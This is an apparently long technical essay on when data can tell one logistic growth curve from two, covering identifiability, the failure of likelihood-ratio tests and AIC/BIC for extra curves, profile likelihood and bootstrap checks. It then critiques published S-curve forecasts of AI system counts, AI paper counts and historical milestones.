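A parameter is identifiable if different values of it imply visibly different data. In exact (or structural) non-identifiability, different parameter values produce the same curve, so they cannot be distinguished with more data of the same kind. In practical non-identifiability, the curves differ too little to notice at the observed dates and noise level. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call a parameter practically non-identifiable if its confidence interval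 is infinite now but would become finite with more measurements of the same kind. Waiting for more data can therefore resolve practical non-identifiability, but resolving the exact kind requires a different model or a different kind of measurement.

### Different parameters, identical curves

If the second curve in the bi-logistic model has a ceiling L2 of zero, its growth rate k2 and midpoint t2 can take any value without changing the total, so the data cannot determine them. If the two curves share a growth rate and a midpoint, they add up to one logistic curve with ceiling L1 + L2. The data then determine only the sum of the ceilings, and ceilings of 300 and 600 users give the same total curve as two ceilings of 450. Swapping the labels of the two curves also leaves the total unchanged, but this affects only their names.

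Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studies the same question for small neural networks whose output is a constant plus a sum of hyperbolic tangent curves. The results carry over because a logistic curve is a shifted and rescaled hyperbolic tangent:

1/(1 + exp(−z)) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2

Only two other exact cases exist, a result that goes back to a 1992 theorem by Sussmann. A curve with a growth rate of zero is a flat line, so it cannot be told apart from any constant in the model. A rising curve equals its ceiling minus a falling curve, so a model that allows a constant and negative growth rates can describe the same wave in two ways. Requiring positive growth rates removes both problems. Outside the exact cases, knowing the total exactly at every date would determine all six parameters.

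The theorem helps less than it seems to, because it assumes that both waves are exactly logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then starts to slow. Even unlimited perfect data from before that point contain no information about the ceiling. Any ceiling fitted to those data would come from the assumed shape, which Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

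### Different curves that look the same

Real data have noise, so parameters close to an exact case cause almost as much trouble as the exact case. Suppose two waves of 500 users each have a growth rate of 0.5 and midpoints in 2018 and 2022. A single logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, a growth rate of 0.42 and a midpoint in 2020 stays within about eight users of their sum at every date. Telling the two descriptions apart would require totals accurate to well under 1% of the ceiling.

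When two such waves overlap heavily, the forecaster also cannot tell how large each one is. If their growth rates are equal and the gap between their midpoints is short compared with the time constant w, the departure from a single curve depends mainly on the product of the two waves' shares of the total, multiplied by the square of the gap. Two equal waves one year apart give 0.5 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.25. Waves with 90% and 10% of the users, about 1.67 years apart, also give 0.25 and produce almost the same total.

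Forecasters more often face a second curve that is still in its early phase. It has the same ridge as an early single curve: the data fix k2 and the combination L2 exp(−k2·t2), but not L2 and t2 separately. Take two candidates for a second wave, both with k = 0.5. One has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 20. The other has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint ln(10)/0.5 years later, in year 24.605:

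| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| 14 | 4.74 | 4.95 |
| 16 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| 18 | 26.9 | 35.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 91 |
| 30 | 99 | 937 |

The curves agree to two decimal places in year 10 and differ by 4% in year 14, but their final levels differ by a factor of ten. In a two-curve fit, the first wave makes the comparison harder because it raises the total, and the measurement error grows with the total. If that wave has levelled off at 1,000 users and the totals are accurate to 1%, the typical error is about 10 users. The two candidates for the second curve differ by less than that until after year 18, when the smaller one has reached 27% of its ceiling.

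A very steep second curve causes a different problem. If the whole rise happens between two yearly observations, the data show only a jump. The height of the jump is well determined, but any midpoint between the two dates fits, as does any sufficiently high growth rate. A change in how users are counted produces the same jump, so a forecaster who gets this kind of fit should check the source of the data.

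### When the increments show two peaks

Many pairs of waves produce only one peak in the yearly increments. For two equal waves, one can calculate exactly how far apart they must be to produce two peaks.

Let p be the share of its ceiling that a wave has reached. A logistic wave grows at the rate kLp(1 − p), and differentiating this rate twice with respect to time gives its curvature:

k³Lp(1 − p)[1 − 6p(1 − p)]

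When two waves have the same L and k, the first has reached some share p at the date halfway between their midpoints, and the second has reached 1 − p, by symmetry. The formula gives the same value for both, so the combined growth rate has a dip at this date only if the square bracket is positive. That requires p(1 − p) < 1/6, or p above (3 + √3)/6, which is about 78.9%.

The increments of two equal logistic waves show two peaks only if the waves' midpoints are more than about 2.63w apart. This is twice the time a wave takes to get from 50% to 78.9% of its ceiling, which is w × ln(0.789/0.211) = 1.317w. It is also about 60% of the 4.4w a wave takes to rise from 10% to 90%. In the example with midpoints in 2018 and 2022, w is two years, so the threshold is about 5.3 years. The midpoints are only four years apart, so the increments have one peak.

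Just above the threshold, the dip is too shallow to see in most data. When the midpoints are 3w apart, growth between the peaks falls only 2% below its peak level, compared with 22% at 4w. For counts of papers or systems, random variation is roughly the square root of the count, so a 2% dip is about the size of the noise in a yearly count of 2,000, and a 22% dip is about the size of the noise in a yearly count of 20. If one wave is much smaller than the other, it may appear only as a shoulder on the larger one even when the midpoints are farther apart.

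A recession can interrupt a single wave and leave a dip in the growth rate, so a second peak does not prove that a second technology has arrived. Precise data can also support two curves without a second peak, for example when a steep wave follows a slow one. In both cases, the forecaster needs a test to choose between one curve and two.

### Why the usual significance test fails

The standard test for adding parameters to a model is the likelihood-ratio test. If errors are independent and normally distributed, it uses the statistic

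T = n ln(S1/S2)

where n is the number of observations, S1 is the sum of squared residuals for the best single curve, and S2 is the sum for the best pair of curves. According to a theorem by Samuel Wilks, if the simpler model is true and the sample is large, T follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra parameters. A second logistic curve adds three, so T should exceed 7.81 in only 5% of one-wave series.

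*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) lists the conditions for this theorem, and a second S-curve violates two of them. The first is that the true parameter values must lie inside the allowed range, not on its edge. If there is only one wave, the true L2 is zero, which is on the edge if heights cannot be negative. The second is that the parameters must be identifiable when the simpler model is true, but k2 and t2 have no effect on the curve when L2 is zero. Statisticians call the second violation Davies's problem, after Robert Davies, who analysed it in 1977 and 1987.

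When there is no second wave, the algorithm places the second curve wherever the noise most resembles one. The usual significance threshold would be appropriate if someone had specified the date and steepness of the second wave before seeing the data. A free search instead picks the best fit from many candidates, so it passes that threshold by chance more often. Grosso and colleagues cite an example from Davies in which the model was a line whose slope may change at an unknown point. A test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them 20.8% of the time.

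The test can also give fewer false positives than its nominal rate. Protassov, van Dyk and colleagues (2002), in *Statistics: Handle with Care*, simulated tests for extra features in the spectra of astronomical objects, again at a nominal 5%. When they tested for an emission line at a known position, the false-positive rate was 2.6%. The constraint on the height should by itself roughly halve the nominal rate, because in about half of noise-only data sets the best unconstrained height is negative and the constraint sets it to zero. With a free position, the rate was 1.5% for a wider emission line but 31.5% for an absorption line. Because the error can go in either direction, a forecaster cannot fix the test by requiring a somewhat larger T.

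Davies also found an approximate correction. Fix k2, move t2 across the range of interest, and at each date compute z, the fitted height of the second curve divided by its standard error. Let M be the highest value of z and V the total of all its rises and falls along the way. The corrected probability of a result this strong is then approximately

p = Φ(−M) + V exp(−M²/2)/√(8π)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With M = 3, the uncorrected probability is 0.13%. If V is 10, the corrected one is 2.4%, about 17 times as high. The correction assumes that the noise level is known, though Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extends the results to linear models in which it has to be estimated. A logistic curve is not linear in its parameters, and the formula covers a search over t2 but not over k2 as well, so for S-curves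 it is best used as a quick check.

Any correction depends on how widely the forecaster searched. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and Grosso and colleagues recommend stating what counted as "elsewhere" with every corrected result. For a two-curve fit, the statement would include the allowed range of midpoints and growth rates, along with any other series or numbers of curves the forecaster tried first. A forecaster who examines twenty series and publishes the one with the clearest second wave needs to correct for searching all twenty.

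### Why AIC and BIC lose their justification

Many published fits skip the significance test and compare models with an information criterion. The Akaike criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2 per parameter to −2 times the log-likelihood, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) adds ln(n) per parameter. The model with the lower score wins. For one curve against two, both amount to comparing T with a different threshold:

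| Rule | Prefers two curves if | Required fall in squared error with 50 observations |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | T > 6 | 11% |
| Likelihood-ratio test at 5% | T > 7.81 | 14% |
| BIC | T > 3 ln(n) | 21% |

The AIC penalty estimates how much a model gains by fitting noise, and it is accurate for large samples if the parameters are identifiable. LaMont and Wiggins (2015), in *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes*, show that it can be inaccurate at every sample size if the parameters are not identifiable. In one example, they fitted seasonal data by repeatedly adding whichever wave component had the largest amplitude. On their scale, which is half the usual one, AIC adds a penalty of 1 per parameter instead of 2. That was correct for a component that stood out clearly, but once only noise was left, the correct penalty for another component was about 2 ln(n), or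 9.2 with 100 observations. Selecting by AIC therefore added components that were mostly noise.

In their second example, AIC's penalty is too large instead. They drew 100 observations from a mixture of four exponential decays, a model with seven parameters. The true penalty was 3.3, less than half of AIC's 7, because the decays overlapped so much that the extra parameters added little flexibility. On average, AIC preferred a single decay even though the four-part model predicted new data better. Adding a second S-curve could resemble either example, since searching freely for a small wave is like choosing the largest component, and fitting two heavily overlapping waves is like fitting the overlapping decays.

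A series whose average or trend changes at an unknown date is an even closer parallel, since the date has no meaning if nothing changed. *The development of an information criterion for Change-Point Analysis* (2015) calls the result of using AIC on such a series "catastrophic failure". *A generalized AIC for models with singularities and boundaries* (2022) points out that people who use AIC seldom discuss the problem.

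BIC instead approximates the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values that the prior allows. The approximation treats the likelihood as a single smooth peak around the best fit. There is no such peak when the second curve is unneeded, because many values of k2 and t2 fit equally well. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) measured the effect for a mixture of two normal distributions with three free parameters, for which BIC's penalty is 3 ln(n). The simulated penalty was 2.98 ln(n) when the data came from two distributions, but 1.62 ln(n) when they came from one, close to the theoretical 1.5 ln(n). BIC's penalty is therefore about twice as large as it should be when the second component is absent.

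This makes BIC err toward too few curves, which is the safer error for most forecasters. Drton and Plummer also note that in many such problems it still selects the right number of components as the sample grows. But a series of 20 or 30 yearly totals is a small sample, and both criteria are reliable only if the assumptions about the errors hold. If errors persist from year to year, a second curve can fit a long run of them, which increases T even though there is no second wave.

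### Profiling the second ceiling

Profile likelihood, the method used to find an interval for a single ceiling, also works for L2. The forecaster refits the other five parameters at each value of L2 and plots n ln(S/S2) against L2, where S is the sum of squared residuals for that refit and S2 is the sum for the best fit. The values of L2 for which this quantity is below 3.84 form an approximate 95% interval.

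*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) distinguishes three shapes of profile. A completely flat profile indicates exact non-identifiability. If the fit gets worse on one side of the best estimate but levels off on the other, the parameter is practically non-identifiable and its confidence interval has only one limit. If the fit gets steadily worse on both sides, the interval is finite.

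For the second wave in the table of early values, suppose the data end in year 14. Ceilings of 100, 1,000 and infinity all give between 4.7 and 5.0 users in that year, while a ceiling of 10 with the same initial growth gives only 3.3. Sufficiently accurate data could therefore rule out a ceiling of 10, but the profile would be almost flat above 100. The forecaster could report that the second wave will add at least a few tens of users and that the data give no upper limit. Plotting the refitted t2 against L2 is also useful, because it can show the two parameters trading off, with the midpoint moving later as the ceiling rises.

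Wieland and colleagues show a case in which ordinary standard errors give a finite interval for a parameter whose profile has no limit on one side. They also describe a version of the method for predictions, which suits forecasters better. The forecaster fixes the predicted total for, say, five years ahead instead of a parameter, and finds the best fit that passes through it. Predictions can be precise even when parameters are not. In the example, the ceiling hardly affects forecasts for year 15 but almost entirely determines forecasts for year 30.

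If the profile still has no upper limit, the forecaster can simplify the model, for example by giving both waves the same growth rate. *Modeling Population Growth in R with the biogrowth Package* (Garre, Koomen and colleagues, 2023) describes software that lets users fix any parameter before fitting for this reason. Fixing a value narrows the interval only by adding an assumption, so the value needs its own evidence. Equal growth rates would not help with an early second wave, because the data already determine its growth rate.

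The profile shows how large a second wave could be if there is one. It cannot establish whether one exists, because the threshold of 3.84 comes from the same theory that does not hold at L2 = 0.

### Simulating the test

The parametric bootstrap can also replace the unreliable threshold for T with one that the forecaster computes for the series at hand:

1. Fit one curve and two curves to the data, and compute T.
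2. Generate 1,000 artificial series from the fitted single curve, with realistic errors as in the bootstrap for a single ceiling.
3. Fit both models to every artificial series, using the same starting points, limits and stopping rules as for the real data.
4. Count the artificial series whose T is at least as large as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

If 180 of the 1,000 one-wave series produce a T at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 18%, even if the chi-squared table gives a different value. The third step matters because a more thorough search finds more patterns in noise. A forecaster who tried fifty starting points on the real data but only one on each artificial series would get a p-value that is too small.

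Protassov and colleagues recommend a Bayesian variant that also draws the simpler model's parameters from their plausible range instead of fixing them at the best fit. This variant gave a p-value of 1.6% for a possible emission line from a distant quasar. They note that the method tends to favor the simpler model, which they consider appropriate when someone claims to have found something new.

A small p-value is evidence only against the particular single curve used to generate the artificial series. One asymmetric curve can look like several symmetric ones, so the forecaster should repeat the test with a single asymmetric curve.

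A large p-value can mean that the data are too weak to reveal a second wave. An analyst can check this by generating another 1,000 series from the fitted two-curve model and counting how often the test detects the second wave. If the test detects it in only 20% of those series, failing to detect a second wave in the real data is little evidence that there was only one.

### Bayesian fits and their priors

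A Bayesian fit returns a distribution for the second curve's ceiling even when the data contain almost no information about it. Suppose the data rule out ceilings below 100 but cannot distinguish higher ones, and the prior gives every tenfold range equal weight. The median estimate is then about 1,000 if the prior stops at 10,000, and about 10,000 if it stops at a million. A reader who sees only one of these medians could easily mistake the effect of the prior for evidence from the data.

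Wieland and colleagues warn that informative priors can hide non-identifiability, and would use them only when they reflect actual knowledge. A forecaster could base a narrow prior on an estimate of how many people could ever use a product, but should not choose one just to make the software converge. The forecaster should therefore state the priors, plot them beside the results and repeat the fit with wider ones.

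Priors affect the choice between one curve and two even more strongly. The usual Bayesian measure is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods. If the data restrict the second midpoint, t2, to a narrow range, widening its uniform prior from 10 years to 100 reduces the Bayes factor for a second curve about tenfold, although the fit is the same. Some penalty for a wide search is reasonable, for the same reason as in the look-elsewhere correction, but its size depends on the width of the prior, which few people could justify to within a factor of ten.

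### Allowing the verdict "ambiguous"

Most model comparisons force a choice between one curve and two, but the software package described in *Sicegar* (Caglar, Teufel and Wilke, 2018) allows a third answer. Caglar, Teufel and Wilke wrote it to classify thousands of recordings of virus growth in single cells, where the signal rises as the virus multiplies and falls if the cell bursts. Its "double-sigmoidal" curve is a rise followed by a fall, so the package cannot be used directly for two rising waves, but its decision procedure is still a useful template.

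The package first checks whether the data contain a signal. It then fits a single and a double sigmoid from many random starting points and applies several checks to each, such as whether the AIC is low enough and whether the curve starts near zero. The single sigmoid must end above 85% of its maximum, and the double sigmoid must end below 75%. If only one curve passes, the package chooses it. If both pass, it chooses the one with the lower AIC, and if neither passes, it classifies the data as "ambiguous".

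In simulations with 55 observations and evenly spread dates, sicegar almost never classified a single sigmoid as a double one when noise of constant size was added. It labeled some series ambiguous once the noise reached about 45% of the curve's height, and nearly all of them at about 100%. But it sometimes classified a double curve as a single one, even without noise, when the fall was small or started near the end of the data. Forecasters face the same difficulty when a second wave has barely begun.

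These results are somewhat flattering, because Caglar and colleagues left out simulated curves that the package would have called ambiguous by definition. They also set the cutoffs by inspecting thousands of fits to their own virus data, and warn that other data may need different ones. For two rising waves, a reasonable rule would be:

- **Two curves:** the bootstrap p-value is below 5% for both a logistic and an asymmetric single curve, and the profile for L2 has an upper and a lower limit.
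- **One curve:** the p-value is above 5%, and simulations show that the test would have detected a second wave of the size that matters at least 80% of the time.
- **Ambiguous:** anything else.

The exact cutoffs are a matter of judgement, but choosing them before fitting prevents the forecaster from adjusting them to get a preferred answer. Many short series will be ambiguous. For these, the forecaster can report what each model predicts and how soon new data could distinguish the models.

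### A good fit to height, a poor fit to growth

Human height is an old case in which a sum of logistic curves fits the level much better than the rate. Children grow quickly in infancy, more slowly for most of childhood, and quickly again at puberty. In the 1970s, R. Darrell Bock and colleagues described this pattern with two logistic curves and later with three. El Lozy (1978), in *A critical analysis of the double and triple logistic growth curves*, objected that a good fit to height could hide a poor fit to the growth rate.

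Suppose a fitted height curve is 1 cm too low for a child at one birthday and 1 cm too high at the next. At a height of around 140 cm, each error is only 0.7%. But the curve overstates that year's growth by 2 cm, when a child of that height may grow 5 or 6 cm a year.

The shape of the logistic curve makes such errors likely. Well past its midpoint, a logistic curve's growth shrinks by a constant factor each year. A child's growth drops steeply after infancy and then stays fairly steady for several years, so a single logistic curve cannot match both periods. The curve meant to describe puberty then makes up part of the difference, which can distort the estimated date and size of the growth spurt. In technology forecasting, the growth rate at the end of the data largely determines the next few years of the forecast, so forecasters should plot the fitted increments against the observed ones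 for any two-curve model.

### Warning signs in a published two-curve fit

- The only evidence for the second curve is a high R² on a running total.
- The data end before the second curve's midpoint, but the authors give its ceiling without an upper limit or a range.
- The midpoints are less than about 2.6w apart, and the increments show only one peak.
- One of the curves rises entirely between two observations, or one of its parameters sits at the limit of the search.
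- The authors chose two curves by AIC, BIC or a standard significance test, with no simulations to check the threshold.
- They compared the two curves only with a single logistic curve, and never with an asymmetric one.
- They do not report how many starting points, split dates or numbers of curves they tried.
- Removing the last one or two observations changes the second ceiling severalfold.

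## Three logistic waves fitted to counts of AI systems and papers

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of three logistic curves to the history of AI since 1950. They conclude that the current wave, based on deep learning, was growing fastest around 2024 and will fade by 2035–2040 unless researchers make a theoretical breakthrough. They infer from this that a technological singularity, explosive growth of machine intelligence beyond the human level, is unlikely in the foreseeable future. The fit has an R² of 0.9996 and several of the warning signs listed above. The published parameters are detailed enough to check it.

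### The data and the fitted waves

The main series is the cumulative number of notable AI systems, taken from the website Our World in Data, which gets it from the research institute Epoch AI. It has 60 time points between 1950 and 2023. Three further series split the systems by whether academia, industry or a collaboration of the two built them.

The model is a constant plus three logistic curves. Each curve has a height L, a midpoint and a time constant w, so there are ten parameters in all. For industry and collaborations, Jin and colleagues used only two waves, because almost all the systems of the first wave came from academia. They fitted the running totals by least squares with the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm and got these estimates:

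| | All systems | Academia | Industry | Collaborations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave: height | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| First wave: midpoint | 1957.3 | 1958.4 | – | – |
| Second wave: height | 63 | 21 | 24 | 4 |
| Second wave: midpoint | 1993.3 | 1986.2 | 1996.3 | 1996.9 |
| Third wave: height | 1,665 | 310 | 597 | 285 |
| Third wave: midpoint | 2024.5 | 2017.6 | 2022.8 | 2021.7 |
| Third wave: time constant (years) | 4.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

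The third wave is 21 times as high as the first two together. At its midpoint it adds L/(4w), or about 96 systems a year.

Jin and colleagues date each wave from 2σ before its midpoint to 2σ after it. Here σ = πw/√3 is the standard deviation of the bell-shaped curve of yearly output, and w is the wave's time constant. For the third wave, σ is 7.9 years, so the wave runs from 2009 to 2040. By 2040 the logistic curve has reached 97% of its ceiling, and yearly output has fallen to a tenth of its peak, or about ten systems. This predicted fade follows from the midpoint, the time constant and the choice of 2σ, so it is not a separate finding. A cutoff of 1σ would have ended the wave in 2032.

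The word "fade" can also mislead, because the total on the same curve more than doubles from 2023 to 2040. The world would therefore produce more notable systems in those 17 years than in the previous 70.

### The choice of three waves

Jin and colleagues used three waves because the familiar history of AI has three booms and two slumps. They did not compare this fit with fits using two or four waves.

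The fitted waves match that history poorly. The second boom, built on expert systems that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, collapsed in the late 1980s, yet the fitted second wave grows fastest in 1993, when funding and interest were low. Its timing also depends heavily on who built the systems. By the 2σ rule, the second wave lasts from 1975 to 1997 in academia, from 1990 to 2003 in collaborations, and from 1950 to 2046 in industry, where it ends 13 years after the third wave. Jin and colleagues interpret the long second wave in the overall series as connecting AI's past with its future. A simpler explanation is that this curve fits the slow background growth that the other two miss.

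They compared the three-wave model with four others on the overall series:

| Model | R² | AIC | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three logistic waves | 0.9996 | 168.55 | 3% |
| Log-periodic power law | 0.9995 | 168.88 | 15% |
| One logistic curve | 0.985 | 371.08 | 50% |
| Exponential | 0.945 | 443.68 | 35% |
| Polynomial | 0.923 | 467.94 | 122% |

The log-periodic power law comes from research on financial bubbles. It describes growth that accelerates, with ever-faster oscillations, toward a critical date at which the formula breaks down. Its AIC is only 0.33 higher than that of the three waves, too small a difference to choose between them even if AIC is a reliable way to compare such models. The standard version has seven parameters, while the three waves have ten. If Jin and colleagues used that version, its BIC would be about six points lower than that of the three waves,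 because BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does. So a model that levels off and one that accelerates toward a critical date fit the same 70 years of data about equally well.

The three-wave model has a much smaller percentage error, but this measure gives great weight to the early decades. A miss of two systems in 1960 counts as much as a miss of more than 100 in 2023. The smaller error is evidence that the model describes the 1950s and 1960s better, but it provides little evidence about the ceiling of the third wave. The three-wave model also fits the academic series clearly better, with an AIC 70 points lower, but for industry and collaborations the gap is only five or six points.

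Jin and colleagues write that the exponential model's poor fit "strongly refutes" the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. But someone can expect exponential growth from deep learning without believing that a single exponential curve extends back to 1950. Jin and colleagues did not fit the relevant alternative, which keeps the first two logistic waves and replaces the third with an exponential. They do make a closer comparison for papers that mention large language models, where a logistic curve has a higher R² than an exponential one. That result was almost guaranteed, because a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best logistic fit can hardly be worse.

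### Parts that do not add up to the whole

The four fits can be checked against each other. The ceilings for academia, industry and collaborations add up to about 1,255 systems, but the ceiling for all systems is about 1,743. This would be harmless if many systems belonged to none of the three groups, for example because government laboratories built them. Evaluating the published curves at different dates shows that this is not the reason:

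| Year | Curve for all systems | Sum of the three separate curves |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 382 | 381 |
| 2023 | 771 | 768 |
| 2026 | 1,057 | 994 |
| 2030 | 1,381 | 1,161 |
| 2040 | 1,699 | 1,247 |
| Ceiling | 1,743 | 1,255 |

(These figures leave out the constants, which should be small because the counts start near zero.)

The three groups account for practically every system up to 2023, so the difference of almost 490 arises entirely after the data end. The midpoints also conflict, because the separate curves put every group past its fastest growth by late 2022, which means their sum must be slowing from then on, whereas growth on the overall curve keeps speeding up until 2024.

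The overall fit probably has a higher ceiling because a logistic curve is assumed to be symmetric. Academic systems took off earlier and more gradually than industrial ones, which gave the overall series a long, gentle start. A logistic curve fitted to that series must have an equally long, gentle finish, and so a higher ceiling. The overall fit and the three separate fits all have an R² above 0.998. The data up to 2023 don't show which ceiling is closer to the truth, and both could be far off.

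The published confidence bands give no hint of this uncertainty. Jin and colleagues compute the standard error of a prediction as

s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σx²)

where s² is the variance of the residuals, n the number of observations, x the date of the prediction and x̄ the average date. This is a formula for a straight line, and even for a straight line the last denominator should be Σ(x − x̄)². It contains no term for the uncertainty in the height, midpoint or time constant of any wave. With the residual variance of the overall fit, about 14.5, it gives a 95% band for 2040 of between one and three systems either way, depending on how one measures time and whether one corrects the denominator. The two forecasts for 2040 in the table differ by about 450.

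A profile interval for the height of the third wave or a bootstrap with errors that accumulate from year to year would have been more informative. Fitting the model to data up to 2015 or 2018 and testing it on later years would have been even simpler.

### Checking the systems curve against newer counts

The overall curve implies about 286 new notable systems from 2024 to 2026, and the three separate curves imply about 226. Epoch AI's database offers a check on these figures, but its counts for the most recent years are always incomplete. Epoch counts a system as notable if, for example, more than 1,000 papers have cited it. Citations take years to accumulate, so Epoch adds some systems to the list years after their release.

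If the last few years before 2023 were also undercounted, the total used in the original fit began to level off too early, so the estimated midpoint is too early and the ceiling too low. A fair test would use a single current download to refit the curves to systems dated up to 2023 and compare their forecasts with the number of systems dated from 2024 on. A count above the forecasts would be strong evidence against the curves, because adding missing systems could only raise it further. A lower count would be ambiguous for several years, because some systems might still be missing.

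### Checking the paper curves

Jin and colleagues also fitted a single logistic curve to the cumulative number of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023, and to the papers in eight subject areas. They call this cross-validation, but in statistics that term usually means predicting data held back from the fit, and they fitted this second series over its full length. The curve for all AI papers has a ceiling of about 389,000, a time constant of 3.1 years and a midpoint at 2024.9, close to the midpoint of 2024.5 for AI systems.

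The agreement between the fitted midpoints is weaker support than it looks. Both series grew during the same boom in deep learning, and both end in 2023, one to two years before those midpoints. In Wagenvoort's simulations, fits to early data placed the midpoint too soon after the last observation. Because the two series end in the same year, their fits could share this error and produce similar midpoints that are both wrong.

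The curve for all papers implies a peak of about 31,500 papers a year around 2025. The curve for computation and language, the area that covers most work on language models, has a ceiling of 34,420 papers and implies a peak of about 4,000 a year around 2022, followed by a fall to about 3,700 in 2024 and 3,100 in 2025. But arXiv's listing for the category, *Authors and titles for 2025*, has 23,690 entries, which is more than seven times the implied number for that year and well above the roughly 14,000 papers implied for all years after 2023 combined.

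The listing may include papers whose main category is a different one, but these would have to make up 87% of the entries to close the gap. More likely, Jin and colleagues counted differently from the start. *Authors and titles for cs.CL in Feb 2024*, which covers a month just after their data end, already has 2,112 entries, over half of what the curve implies for the whole year. Output cannot have risen that much in two months. The gap in levels is therefore not just a forecasting error, and a fair test has to compare growth instead. The listings are inconclusive for this category because a single month is too little to show whether output rose or fell between 2024 and 2025.

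A wider comparison is more informative. According to arXiv's own *Article statistics for 2025*, authors submitted 136,823 computer science papers that year, not counting papers cross-listed from other fields. The figure for 2022 was 70,084. Next to the curve for all AI papers, this gives:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers implied by the curve | 23,600 | 31,300 | 32% |
| All computer science papers | 70,084 | 136,823 | 95% |
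| Implied AI share | 34% | 23% | |

If the curve were right, AI's share of computer science papers would have shrunk by about a third in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, which is very hard to believe. The comparison does not depend much on how Jin and colleagues defined an AI paper, as long as they used the same definition throughout, because the 2022 value comes from a part of the curve they fitted to data.

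Counts restricted to AI categories also point to faster growth than the curve does. MoClaw, a vendor's research blog, added up submissions in arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence, computation and language, and machine learning. The sum rose from 17,635 in 2018 to 114,888 in 2025, a factor of 6.5, while the curve implies a factor of 3.2. In the latest twelve months covered, the sum was 147,565. Some of this growth may not reflect additional papers, since a paper listed in two of the categories may count twice and authors may cross-list more than they used to. The categories also differ from those in the fit. The eight subjects that Jin and colleagues name include cryptography and data structures, much of which is unrelated to AI. They do not include artificial intelligence, which *Computer Science (since January 1993)* lists as a separate category.

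None of these counts matches the original series exactly, but together they make a peak in 2025 unlikely. If the peak comes later, the estimated ceiling of 389,000 papers is also too low.

Jin and colleagues also fit logistic curves to the number of internet users and the average number of transistors in new graphics processors. Both curves approach their ceilings after 2035, and Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that data and computing power will become bottlenecks. But a ceiling on either series would not by itself limit the data or computing power available for training. People can keep producing text and video after the number of users stops growing, and a company can train a larger model on more processors even if each processor stops improving.

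### What the counts measure

Even an accurate forecast of these counts would not support the conclusion about the singularity. Each notable system adds one to the total, whether it is a 1950s program that learned to recognize simple shapes or a model that writes software. The count measures how many projects drew enough attention to be listed, which depends on the number of research groups, the cost of building a competitive system, how openly companies publish, and the judgement of the people who keep the list.

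The academic series shows how such a count can slow down while capability grows. The yearly number of new academic systems peaked in 2017 or 2018 on the fitted curve. AI systems became far more capable afterward, but the best ones also became too expensive for most universities to train. The same could happen in industry. If twenty companies each released two notable models a year and rising costs forced all but five to stop, the yearly count would fall from 40 to 10, even if the remaining companies' models were improving faster than before.

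Paper counts can overstate progress in AI because they also rise when more people enter the field, when employers reward publication, and when language models make papers quicker to write. A surge in papers may follow a breakthrough in capability or only a rise in interest. The growth in arXiv submissions since 2023 is good evidence against the fitted paper curve, but only weak evidence that AI has progressed faster.

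A logistic fit to a count of systems or papers can at best forecast that count. Using it to forecast capability would require evidence that capability and the count have moved together, and Jin and colleagues give none.

### Modis's fourteen milestones

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, fits an S-curve to a much longer history, in which AI is the latest event. He collected 128 turning points since the domestication of fire and grouped them into 14 milestones. The printing press belongs to the ninth, the steam engine to the tenth, and the internet to the thirteenth. AI, dated 2023, is the fourteenth. The events come from Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer, a list by Modis and a colleague, and 25 events that ChatGPT supplied and Modis edited. Four other scientists each suggested one or two additions.

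Modis derives the complexity that each milestone added to human life from the milestones' dates, because he has no direct measure of it. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all 14 milestones are equally important, so the added complexity is inversely proportional to that time. He fits the bell-shaped derivative of a logistic curve to these values, with the milestone's number on the horizontal axis instead of the date. The curve peaks between the thirteenth and fourteenth milestones, so he expects the gaps between milestones to lengthen from now on. The fit places the next milestone in 2050–2052 and the one after it in 2085–2092.

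The curve contributes little to the first of these forecasts. From the ninth milestone on, the gaps are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. Assuming that the next gap will equal the last one, with no curve at all, gives 2051 (2023 plus 28).

The forecast also depends heavily on how the milestones are dated. Modis dates a milestone by when society began to feel its impact, which for AI he takes to be 2023. One could also argue for 2012, when a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and companies began to invest heavily in the technique. The last gap would then be 17 years instead of 28, which would raise the value for the thirteenth milestone by about 65%. The last three gaps would be 55, 44 and 17 years, giving much less reason to think the acceleration is ending.

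Modis himself raises a deeper objection, that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which alone could make milestones seem to crowd together toward the present. He replies that the greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, and that the forecasts depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance. The second point weakens the fit, because it leaves about five gaps between milestones to determine a curve with three parameters. His grouping method may also add to the crowding, because he sorted the events into time bins that get wider further back, which favors clusters whose spacing shrinks toward the present.

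It is also unclear what would count as a failed forecast. Modis's earlier work pointed to a milestone around 2033, with AI as one of the candidates, and he now says that AI arrived ten years early. But Modis himself decided that AI qualified and when it had arrived. Without a rule set in advance for recognizing a milestone, those decisions will be just as open to choice in 2051.

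## Exponential, one S-curve or two fitted to METR's time horizons

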